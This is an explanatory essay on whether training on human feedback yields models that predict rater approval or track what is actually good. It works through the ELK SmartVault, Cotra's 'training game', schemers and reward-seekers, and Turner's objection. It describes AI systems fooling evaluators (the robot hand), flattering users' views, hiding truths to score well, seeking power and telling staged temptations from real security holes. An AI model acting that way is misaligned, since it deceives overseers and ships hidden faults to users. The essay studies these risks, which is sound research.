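# Predicting Approval or Tracking Goodness: How Training on Human Feedback Generalizes

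## How training on human feedback leaves two rules equally well supported

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where people can recognise a good output but can't write down a formula for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the main method for fine-tuning AI models, and adds that positive feedback from people is a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour.

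One flaw in human feedback is that people can judge an output reliably only if they can check it, and models produce many outputs that people can't check. A model trained on feedback about the checkable outputs might do what is actually good on the rest, or what people would take to be good. The feedback fits both rules. The question is whether training tends to produce the first or the second, and why.

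### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the model wrote answers to about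 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them, with no human involved. After each batch, an algorithm performed a gradient update. It calculated, for every parameter, whether a small increase or decrease would make the high-scoring answers more likely, and moved the parameter slightly in that direction. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a way of choosing outputs.

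Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained on human feedback, to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that this training aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

The design goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who trained simulated robots and players of Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. To limit the human attention required, the researchers fitted a reward model to these choices. They used a formula that converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. With this model, they needed feedback on less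 than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and scored the rest by predicting what a person would have said.

The usual intuition for using comparisons, which Lambert gives in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer need not be right, only better than the alternatives shown. Training has become more elaborate since InstructGPT. By 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, and part of the reward comes from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. AI models also supply some of the preference judgments, in a proportion that Lambert describes as unknown. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, so the policy retains some of the pretrained model's habits.

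Here, a rater is a human who judges outputs for training, and a grader is whatever produces the training score, which could be a rater, a reward model, another AI model or a set of tests. The argument is easiest to follow with raters, but it also applies to other graders. For example, a set of tests catches only the faults that its writers thought to test for.

### Two rules and a coding assistant

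Training on examples gives a network a general pattern of behaviour, here called its rule, which also determines what it does on cases outside the training data. An approval-predicting rule is to do what the raters would approve, where "approve" here means the rating they would actually give with the time and tools they had in training. A goodness-tracking rule is to do what is actually good, or on questions of fact to say what is true, whether or not a rater could tell. A network can follow either rule without containing a sentence that states it.

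Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on tasks that each call for a program of about fifty lines. The raters are competent programmers, and each has half an hour per task and a machine to run code on. They read every line, run the programs, and prefer the one that works, without making mistakes. Each task is a rater-checkable case, meaning that the rater can tell a good output from a bad one with the time and tools given. An assistant writes the working program under either rule, because the raters approve of it if the rule is approval-predicting, or because it is the good one if the rule is goodness-tracking.

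Suppose that, after training, a user asks for a 3,000-line change to a billing system. One version is tidy and passes every test, but it charges a customer twice when a payment request times out and the system resends it. The fault lies in how two distant files interact. The other version handles the repeated request correctly, but it needs an ugly extra table and comes with a note that one of the existing tests is wrong and now fails. A rater with half an hour won't find the double charge and would prefer the tidy version. The approval-predicting assistant therefore delivers the tidy version, while the goodness-tracking assistant delivers the ugly one.

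The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Google's guide for its own programmers, *Small CLs*, treats 100 lines as usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 as usually too large. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats the advice to review no faster than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, 3,000 lines take about two working days. Reviewers also pay less attention to each file in a larger change. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review, and found that each additional file was associated with a drop of about 8.7% in the odds that any given file received a comment. If that rate holds for larger changes, the odds with twenty extra files are about a sixth as high.

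However, length is only a proxy for how checkable a program is. In the same data, bundles of around ten files had the fewest later bug fixes, and both smaller and larger bundles had more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give a reviewer too little context. Some fifty-line programs contain faults that no rater would find, so they fall outside the rater-checkable cases despite being short.

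Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give nearly the same example and prove the general result it suggests. Their agent labels code as correct or incorrect, with feedback from an engineer whose labels are always right in training. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's label are then both optimal in training, but they give different answers on code whose failures are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem assumes an evaluator who never errs on the training distributions but does err somewhere outside them, and a training method that does not favor any one of the agents that perform optimally in training. Such a method may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.

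Gradient training is very unlikely to be indifferent between the two rules, because it has an inductive bias, a tendency to find one rule rather than another when both fit the data equally. The theorem shows that the data support both rules equally, but not which one real training will find.

### Why more of the same data does not help

The difference between the two assistants doesn't matter to a customer who only asks for fifty-line programs, because both write the same code. They differ only when nobody can check the work in the time available, which is also when a fault is most likely to reach customers.

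The obvious remedy is more ratings. Think of the two rules as rival hypotheses and write down the odds between them:

odds after training = odds before training × (fit of the approval-predicting rule ÷ fit of the goodness-tracking rule)

When raters can check a case, both rules pick the same output, so the fraction that multiplies the odds is exactly 1. Adding fifty thousand short programs therefore leaves the odds unchanged. Gradient training does not perform this calculation, but the result still holds because the loss (the number that training reduces) depends only on outputs for training cases, and both rules give the same outputs there. The extra programs do rule out cruder rules, such as always writing the shortest program that runs, but the choice between these two rules depends on the odds before training, meaning the inductive bias.

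Separating the two rules requires a case where they give different outputs and somebody attaches the correct label. But whoever can supply that label has checked the case. Better tools do let raters check more cases. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) measured how well AI review agents find bugs that humans had confirmed. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change went into the main code, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The lower figure is more relevant here because it concerns bugs that got past human review. Even that figure somewhat overstates how well the tools work, because a benchmark of this kind can contain only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. A company whose raters use such an agent can check longer changes than before, but it still can't separate the two rules on changes that its raters can't check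 even with the agent.

It is also hard to find out afterwards how the training went. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses research tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Developers can train on an easier task and hope that good performance carries over, but they can't directly measure whether it did if nobody can evaluate the harder task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either understanding generalization well enough to predict it or getting better at evaluating the hard task. For experiments, they propose tasks that an expert can check but a novice can't, so that the expert can supply the correct answers.

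### The robot hand of 2017

Early work on training from human feedback already showed that behavior can look right to evaluators when it isn't. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work of Christiano and his colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects while human evaluators judged its attempts on video. The policy learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

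The post describes policies that trick the evaluators, but the network did not have to contain any model of them. Hand positions that looked like grasps scored well, and gradient updates made them more common. The evaluators made mistakes during training, so the feedback favoured the appearance of a grasp over a real one. This differs from the case of the coding assistant, where every rating is correct and the feedback still supports both rules equally. The white lines made it possible to check for a real grasp, and they could be added because someone had noticed that the hand was empty.

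### What "good" means here

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, return to the robot hand, with a ball as the object, and say where the error lay. The evaluators wanted the right thing, a hand that grips the ball. They were wrong about what had happened. In a simplified version of the notation, a person cares about certain features of an outcome, each with a weight *w*. Let *t* be the degree to which a feature is truly present, and *b* the degree to which the person believes it to be present after looking at the evidence. Then:

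true value = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + …

rating = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …

The weights are the same in both lines. For the feature "the hand holds the ball", *t* was 0 and *b* was 1, and the same is true of "charges each customer once" for the tidy billing change. A real person's values are surely messier than a weighted sum, but it is useful to separate values from beliefs. "Good" means what the raters themselves would want if they saw everything relevant, which is what the first line measures. A case is rater-checkable when the raters' beliefs are accurate enough that both lines rank the outputs in the same order. Lang and Forré give two reasons why beliefs go wrong. A person may see only part of what happened, as with the robot hand, or may see all of it but be unable to work out what it means, as with a long proof or 3,000 lines of code.

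Whether raters agree is a separate question, since ten raters can agree perfectly and all miss the double charge. Developers seem to neglect this question; *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most major RLHF papers report no agreement statistics. Whether the model is capable enough is also separate, since an assistant that cannot detect the double charge may deliver it under either rule. What goodness ultimately consists in is a problem for moral philosophy, which the definition above avoids by taking the raters' own values as given. That definition is questioned later, because a model that learned about goodness from human writing may have no notion of it apart from what people judge to be good.

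## The human simulator and the direct translator

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Paul Christiano describes how the two rules would apply to a model that answers questions. He imagines a developer who trains an AI model both to make money and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the developer's account. People supply the training answers, but only for questions they can answer reliably. If the model buys a stock because it expects a merger, the developer wants to hear about the merger.

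Christiano thinks a model could naturally learn either of two policies from this training. The intended policy is to answer honestly, by translating the model's own picture of the world into ordinary language. The instrumental policy is to give whatever answer scores well, which here means predicting what a person would have answered. On questions of fact, the intended policy tracks goodness and the instrumental policy predicts approval. A different loss function would not remove the problem, because a model can learn to produce whatever the new function rewards.

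### Two reasons to expect the instrumental policy

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano explains that training might find the instrumental policy partly because people make predictable errors. If they regularly overlook something, a model that predicts their answers matches the labels, while an honest model gives the right answer and gets a higher loss. The fraction in the odds formula above is then no longer 1, and even a small advantage for the predicting model eventually dominates if the developer keeps collecting data. Friedl and colleagues prove a strict version of this, in which every agent that performs optimally gives the evaluator's answers if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern.

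The other reason applies even if people make no mistakes. A model that predicts events needs machinery for predicting people, who cause many of those events. The instrumental policy can reuse this machinery to work out which answer a person would put in the training set. The intended policy needs new machinery to translate between the model's internal representations and natural language, and specifying what words mean takes a lot of information.

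Christiano illustrates this with made-up figures. Specifying the model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits, answering honestly takes another 10,000, and predicting human answers takes another 1,000. If each extra bit halves the odds that training finds a rule, the instrumental policy starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the honest one. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether gradient training penalizes length this strictly.

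### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned the contrast into an example specific enough to analyse. The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond, with a camera and many moving parts. The owner can watch the camera feed but doesn't know how to operate the parts, so an AI system operates them.

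The core of the system is a predictor, a network that uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video this second model rates highest.

An action sequence can lead to a video of a safe diamond either because the diamond is safe or because someone has put a picture of it in front of the lens. Humans judge both cases the same way, so the search may select either kind of sequence. Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras would be sensible, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool those too.

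However, the predictor seems to have the missing information. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its computation must somehow reflect the picture in front of the lens. The proposal is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The problem of training a reporter to reveal the predictor's information is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

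The obvious way to train the reporter is to use only cases people understand. A weak AI system operates the vault, and people follow what it does and answer questions about the result. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger system does things people can't follow.

### How each reporter computes its answer

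To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of how things depend on one another, with probabilities attached. Each node stands for something that can take different values, such as whether the diamond is in the room. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. Inference means fixing the nodes whose values are known and calculating the probabilities of the others.

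A small example shows how a person can reason correctly and still get the wrong answer. Suppose the person starts with these probabilities:

- 95% that the diamond stays in the room
- 4.9% that a thief takes it and leaves the camera alone
- 0.1% that a thief takes it and leaves a perfect picture in front of the lens

The video then shows a diamond, which rules out the second possibility and raises the probability that the diamond is in the room to 95 ÷ 95.1, or about 99.9%. The person has also seen the action sequence, but it is a long list of motor commands that they don't understand. The predictor's net can interpret the commands and gives a probability close to 1 that they let a thief in and slid a picture in front of the lens. It predicts the same video as it would for a safe diamond.

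One reporter that training could find is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The person's net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, giving what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the human node to the matching value. It then answers the question from the human nodes, and in this example the answer is no.

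Another possible reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor and runs the inference a person would run on them. It arrives at 99.9% and answers yes. So it fills in the human nodes with what the person would believe after watching the video, while the direct translator uses what the person should believe.

The table shows how both would answer "Is the diamond in the room?" in three cases, assuming the predictor has worked out what happened in each.

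| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible theft: a thief carries the diamond out in front of the camera | The theft, then an empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Obvious tampering: a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, but it slips off | A photograph, then an empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering: a thief puts a perfect picture in front of the lens | A safe diamond | No | Yes | None |

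The third case has no label because the weak system that produced the training cases can't tamper this well. If such a case got into the data, a person would confidently label it "yes", which would favor the human simulator. A label from someone who has only watched the video can never favor the direct translator, because the human simulator by definition gives the same answer as that person.

The direct translator can also be wrong, because if a thief fools the predictor too, the direct translator passes on the predictor's mistake. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which are true, from honest answers, which give whatever the model considers most probable. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable model that has enough information to work out the answer. For any other model, a goodness-tracking rule can at best answer questions of fact truthfully as far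 as the model can tell.

### What equal loss proves

Like the two coding assistants, the two reporters have the same loss on correctly labeled training cases, so the training strategy can't guarantee a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. They consider it plausible at first sight that the strategy works, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

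*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account, suggests that the model will choose between the two reporters for inscrutable reasons or "just flip a coin". The comparison to a coin flip is misleading because the inductive bias of gradient training could strongly favor either reporter.

Equal loss is also easy to achieve. A reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it answers "banana", fits the data perfectly if none of the data comes from 2022. Christiano and colleagues ignore rules like this because they expect ordinary regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated rules, to exclude them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because people did produce the labels, so a rule that predicts people's answers is in a sense correct about where the labels came from.

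The argument establishes so little about probabilities because it comes from a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works internally and a bad reporter that would still do well in training. The builder can reply that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter instead. If neither reply succeeds, the builder has to propose a new strategy.

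The breaker's scenario only has to be possible, not likely, so Christiano and colleagues can assume Bayes nets while agreeing that real networks are messier. They want strategies that work in the worst case because they fear a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

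They also put less weight on one of Christiano's earlier worries, that the reporter would reuse the predictor's machinery for predicting people. In the SmartVault example, the human simulator models people on its own, so preventing reuse would not rule it out. The human simulator could still be simpler than a direct translator if the predictor's net is very large and unlike a person's.

### A simulator that reasons better than people

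The builder's next proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the person watching. A human operator runs the vault, tries to fool human observers, and then answers the questions. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning now gets this training case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

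Christiano and colleagues answer with an improved simulator. It still uses the human Bayes net and starts from the video and the actions, but it makes the best inference it can from them instead of copying how people reason. It can check all hundred vulnerabilities, including number 9. It misses the operator's tampering only if the predictor misses it too, in which case the direct translator is also wrong. So the two reporters again have the same loss.

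*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formula for an idealized human who reasons in this way:

HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))

Here *q* is the question, *ω* is what the person observes, *s* is a possible course of events in the person's model of the world, and *O*(*s*) is what the person would observe if *s* happened. The idealized human keeps only the possibilities that match the observations, works out their probabilities, and answers accordingly. The real simulator can only approximate this, since some inference problems are too hard for any computer.

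Even perfect inference can't reveal a possibility that is missing from the human's model of the world. If a stronger AI system hides the diamond's theft by corrupting the camera's memory, using a fact about transistors that no human knows, the improved simulator reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports the theft.

In the billing example, the company could ask engineers to plant subtle faults in long programs and then label those programs. An assistant that predicts what a rater would conclude in half an hour would then do badly in training, while one that predicts what a tireless engineer would conclude would do well. The second assistant would also avoid the double charge, because engineers understand double charges once they find them. If the labels are clean, this improved simulator goes wrong only on faults that humans can't understand. If the labels contain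 the engineers' habitual mistakes, a simulator that copies those mistakes fits them better.

Christiano and colleagues continue the game for several more rounds. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but gradient descent may discover some things far more efficiently than people can learn them, even with such help. People could instead adopt whichever Bayes net makes the best predictions, but that net might have no node for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues then try penalizing complexity and computation time, but whether this works depends on how the two reporters compare in size and speed.

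### From answering questions to choosing actions

The reporter only answers questions, whereas the coding assistant chooses what to write, but the two rules still do equally well in training. Christiano and colleagues note that their problem applies almost word for word to any system trained by gradient descent that has acquired knowledge useful for its task. Friedl and colleagues derive their impossibility theorem from a lemma about any two goals that call for the same behavior throughout training but very different behavior elsewhere, so the result covers programs as well as answers.

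The argument that the model has the relevant knowledge is weaker for a policy trained on approval. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly, but training on approval doesn't reward a policy for representing a fault that no rater ever notices. The policy may deliver the tidy billing change because nothing in its network represents the double charge.

Pretraining could still have supplied the knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which applies the contrast between the two reporters to language models, collects evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. For example, models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found patterns in their internal activity that track truth. A coding model could therefore plausibly recognise the double charge, though none of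 this evidence is about that particular fault.

In the notation used earlier for the robot hand, a direct translator supplies the model's best estimate of *t*, the degree to which each feature is truly present. A goodness-tracking policy also needs the weights *w*, such as how much a double charge matters compared with an ugly table, and it has to act on them. An assistant could therefore contain a perfect direct translator and still follow the approval-predicting rule. It would deliver the tidy version because raters prefer it, and admit to the double charge if asked.

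Honest answers would still be very useful, because raters could ask about double charges before giving their ratings. Christiano and colleagues hope to use honest answers in roughly this way to build a better reward. But they acknowledge that, even with honest answers, a policy trained on that reward might behave well in training and catastrophically afterwards.

Perfect feedback is also harder to give for actions than for answers to questions. The people who train a reporter choose the questions and can leave out any they can't answer. But a policy produces its own outputs, and even on a fifty-line task it may write a program with a fault the rater won't find. If the rater approves the program, training makes the policy more likely to write similar ones. The two rules continue to score equally only if raters correctly judge everything the policy tries, which is a much stronger requirement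 than choosing tasks that look easy.

### What it means for a model to know something

The direct translator reports what the model knows, but it isn't clear what that means. A commenter on *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* objected that Christiano had given no way to tell a "real" answer from a "fake" one. The commenter argued that any real answer is ultimately a human answer, because people set up the whole process.

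Christiano replied that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but that imitating a person is clearly different, since people can be mistaken or manipulated. His example was a model that reports that no one entered a datacenter when someone had in fact entered and altered the surveillance logs. The commenter responded that "no one" might reasonably mean "no unauthorized person". The phrase is ambiguous in that way, but the report would still be false if an intruder had falsified the logs.

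Christiano and colleagues deal with the objection by restricting the problem to clear cases. A breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The evidence for the last condition is most convincing when the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but they don't count a doubtful answer as a failure if the diamond's atoms are replaced one at a time over many years. They don't expect a formal definition of knowledge until someone solves the problem, and they rely on human judgment in the meantime.

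This is a good reply for the SmartVault, where a reporter that calls the stolen diamond safe is wrong on any reasonable definition. It is a less complete description of what the direct translator does in general. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't precisely specify the functions that translate between the two nets, or even give a reason why such functions must exist. Friedl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the model and the people use the same set of variables. If nothing in the predictor's net corresponds to a human concept, it may be unclear what a direct translator should answer, but the human simulator still has a definite answer because it needs only the video and the actions.

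The same limit affects the coding assistant. "This change charges some customers twice" is a concrete claim about the world, and an assistant that denies it while correctly predicting the charges is clearly wrong. Engineers who know all the facts, though, may still disagree about a claim like "This is the better design." The ELK argument makes clear what tracking goodness means for the first kind of claim, but it was not designed to settle the second.

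## The argument that training rewards playing the training game

The two reporters in the ELK report score equally in training because every training label is correct. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that real feedback contains mistakes, and that these would push a capable model towards whatever its graders reward. Her essay is mainly about how AI systems might take power from people, but it depends on an argument about which behavior human feedback selects.

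### From human feedback to the training game

Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist does at a computer. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks as varied as proofs, software, games and business advice. Cotra calls this "human feedback on diverse tasks." People judge much of the work, though they sometimes rely on an automatic measure such as the score in a game. Training pushes Alex to collect as much reward as it can by the end of each episode. Magma also penalizes lying, cheating and lawbreaking when its staff notice them. Cotra assumes that this process produces a model able to automate research, with the broad understanding and planning ability that research requires.

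Cotra's next premise is that such a model would understand how it is scored. She calls this situational awareness and treats it as a matter of degree. Most dogs seem to know that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and a literature student knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. Cotra expects Alex to understand more than the student because its training provides so much evidence about how it is scored. Raters' scores reflect what they notice and believe, Alex can read papers on machine learning, and Magma wants it to be good at writing the kind of code that trains models like Alex.

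The most important premise is that honest, helpful behavior sometimes scores lower than behavior fitted to the scorer. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding the discovery than for announcing it. Today's raters presumably have mistaken convictions too. They also respond to charm and underrate rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many people. A plan that makes Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day may therefore score higher than one that would survive a rare shortage. The billing change is another example if it turns up in training, because the rater prefers the version with the double charge.

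If all this holds, a model that behaves honestly except when dishonesty would score better gets more reward than one that is always honest, and gradient updates favor it. Cotra describes such a model as "playing the training game". It makes its behavior look as good as possible to the people training it, and knowingly disregards what they want when that conflicts with reward.

She argues that the obvious fixes would change how Alex plays the training game but would still reward playing it. Magma could have Alex answer people who think the Earth is flat, and have people who know it is round grade the answers. Alex might learn from this to always be honest, but it would score at least as well by satisfying the best-informed raters Magma can hire. Magma could also stage temptations and punish Alex for giving in, which teaches Alex to avoid temptations that people could have staged. But if Alex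 finds a security hole using facts about hardware that nobody at Magma knows, it can infer that the opportunity is probably real.

### What was conjecture in 2022

Parts of this were already true when Cotra wrote. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human feedback, and Magma uses essentially the same techniques on harder and more varied tasks, at a larger scale. Researchers had also seen graders reward the wrong thing, as with the robot hand of 2017. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) collects further cases. Some language models produced text that scored very highly with the reward model but badly with human raters. Others, trained with RLHF, matched their answers to a person's stated views regardless of truth, which is close to what Cotra's argument predicts. These cases show that such behavior can raise a model's score, but not how often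 honesty lowers it.

When Cotra wrote her essay, situational awareness was conjecture. In the *Appendices*, she wrote that the models of the time lacked the creativity and awareness to play the training game. She said that drawing lessons about Alex from those models was like aliens experimenting on mice to find out whether human visitors would conquer the aliens. Early tests, which asked models about their own architecture and training, were inconclusive. Ngo and colleagues later asked a version of GPT-4 such questions, and it answered 85% correctly without being shown any examples. But answering questions about its training is much less than using that knowledge unprompted to choose actions, which is the ability that worries Ngo and colleagues.

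The last step, from an advantage on some tasks to a general policy of playing the game, is an inference that nobody has shown to be correct. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) reports signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models, but cautions that this kind of evidence can show that a model is misaligned without showing what its goal is.

### Three reasons for the same behavior

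Cotra's definition requires a model to act "knowingly", but a model can also exploit its graders without knowing anything about them, as the robot hand may have done. The coding assistant may likewise deliver the tidy billing change out of habit, because tidy code that passed its tests scored well in training.

The assistant may instead be a terminal reward-seeker, which represents how raters score its work and aims at a high score for its own sake. It works out that a rater with half an hour won't find the double charge, and it considers nothing else when deciding what to do.

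Or it may make the same calculation because it wants the score for some further purpose. This is instrumental reward-seeking, and the purpose usually discussed is power. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the word "schemers" only for models that seek reward in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A model with long-term goals may foresee that if it scores badly, training will produce a successor that doesn't share those goals, which gives it a reason to score well whatever the goals are.

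Each of these assistants writes the same program, but they should behave differently when they can get a high score without anything that normally accompanies it. Developers could give a model real control over its weights and its reward inside an isolated container. A terminal reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it. A schemer should decline, because it would expose itself and lose later influence. An assistant that acts from habit has no particular reason to change the reward. Redwood Research calls this an honest test, and points out that a model may not believe the offer and may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behavior away.

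"Reward" is ambiguous. A commenter on *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, an essay on why misalignment could be hard to notice, asks whether performing well means that a rater approves, that a number on a chip is high, that nobody later revises the number, or that the update to the weights goes through. These usually coincide in training, so training does little to determine which one a model learns to pursue. A reward-seeker might also seek reward for a single episode or for every copy of itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* tentatively estimates a 55% chance that a near-future reward-seeker would be the single-episode kind.

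The important difference for comparing approval with goodness is how well each motive generalizes. A model that predicts the rater can do what the rater would approve of on a 3,000-line code change even if nobody ever rated one that long, while a bundle of habits matches the raters' approval only on tasks that resemble those in training.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people move too quickly from "training rewards this" to "the model pursues reward". He was discussing policy-gradient methods, which RLHF commonly uses. In these methods, reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action.

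Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network while it is processing trash and bins, so the update strengthens the parts that recognize, reach for and carry trash. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner sees no reason for it to then seize the button, because its decisions come from computations about trash and nothing has strengthened computations about buttons. If the robot understood the situation, it would foresee that pressing the button repeatedly would make it care about buttons and leave trash on the floor. Given what it cares about now, that is a reason to leave the button alone.

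Turner also thinks the argument from selection would support too many conclusions, including false ones. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but few people try to maximize their number of descendants. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Some theorems do guarantee that a learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward, but they require conditions such as trying every action often enough. An agent that never takes a highly rewarded action isn't reinforced for it, just as a person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it.

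One reply, which *When is reward ever the optimization target* attributes to the writer Gwern, is that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The imaginary SmartVault system, which searches for the highest-rated plan, clearly aims at a score. Turner accepts that a system built to maximize reward would do so, but he claims that policy-gradient training need not produce such a system.

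A more damaging reply is that a language model, unlike Turner's robot, has learned about reinforcement learning from text before it is first rewarded. The robot begins with no idea of reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Cotra wrote in her *Appendices* that a model which already has the concept might latch onto maximizing reward almost immediately. Turner has since conceded that he overlooked this in 2022, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then. If the thought "a rater will like this" occurs while the model writes a program that scores well, an update can strengthen that thought along with the programming. If the thought occurs across many kinds of task, all of them can strengthen it, whereas a thought about database tables is strengthened only by tasks with databases.

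Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that, given a clear choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time. He doesn't count a model that writes the expected test answers into its program, because he thinks it has found an unintended way to pass the tests and need not care about the reward signal itself. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never altered its own reward function when it had the chance.

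Cotra's conclusion depends less on this disagreement than it may seem. She thought it very plausible that Alex would end up with motives other than reward, and she used the same comparison with evolution. But she argued that most such motives would also lead a model that understands its situation to play the training game. Turner's own example of the robot illustrates why. If the robot refuses the button because it wants to keep caring about trash, it has the same reason to avoid other updates that would change what it cares about, and getting good scores may be a way to avoid them.

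The objection doesn't favor goodness-tracking rules either. If updates strengthen whatever computations led to reward, then when raters reward tidy code with hidden faults, updates strengthen the habits that produce such code. Turner's account does suggest that these habits will be narrower and less ambitious than the pursuit of reward, which matters for how dangerous the model is.

### The behavioral selection model

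In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to compare these possibilities. They treat a motivation as a pattern inside the network that influences what the network does. The actions a pattern causes can increase or decrease that pattern's influence. To predict what will drive a network after training, they ask which patterns cause actions that increase their own influence.

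They draw the consequences as a causal graph, with arrows from each event to the events it helps to bring about. Much simplified, the main path is:

action → work looks good to the grader → reward → gradient update → influence on behavior in deployment → long-term power

A pattern can aim at any point along this path. Redwood Research describes three families that would do as well as possible in training:

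- Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment, or at something just before it on the path, such as reward. Terminal reward-seekers belong here.
- Schemers aim at something that comes after influence, such as long-term power, and want influence as a means.
- Optimal kludges are mixtures of motives aimed at earlier points, such as passing the tests or pleasing the user, which together happen to produce the highest-scoring behavior.

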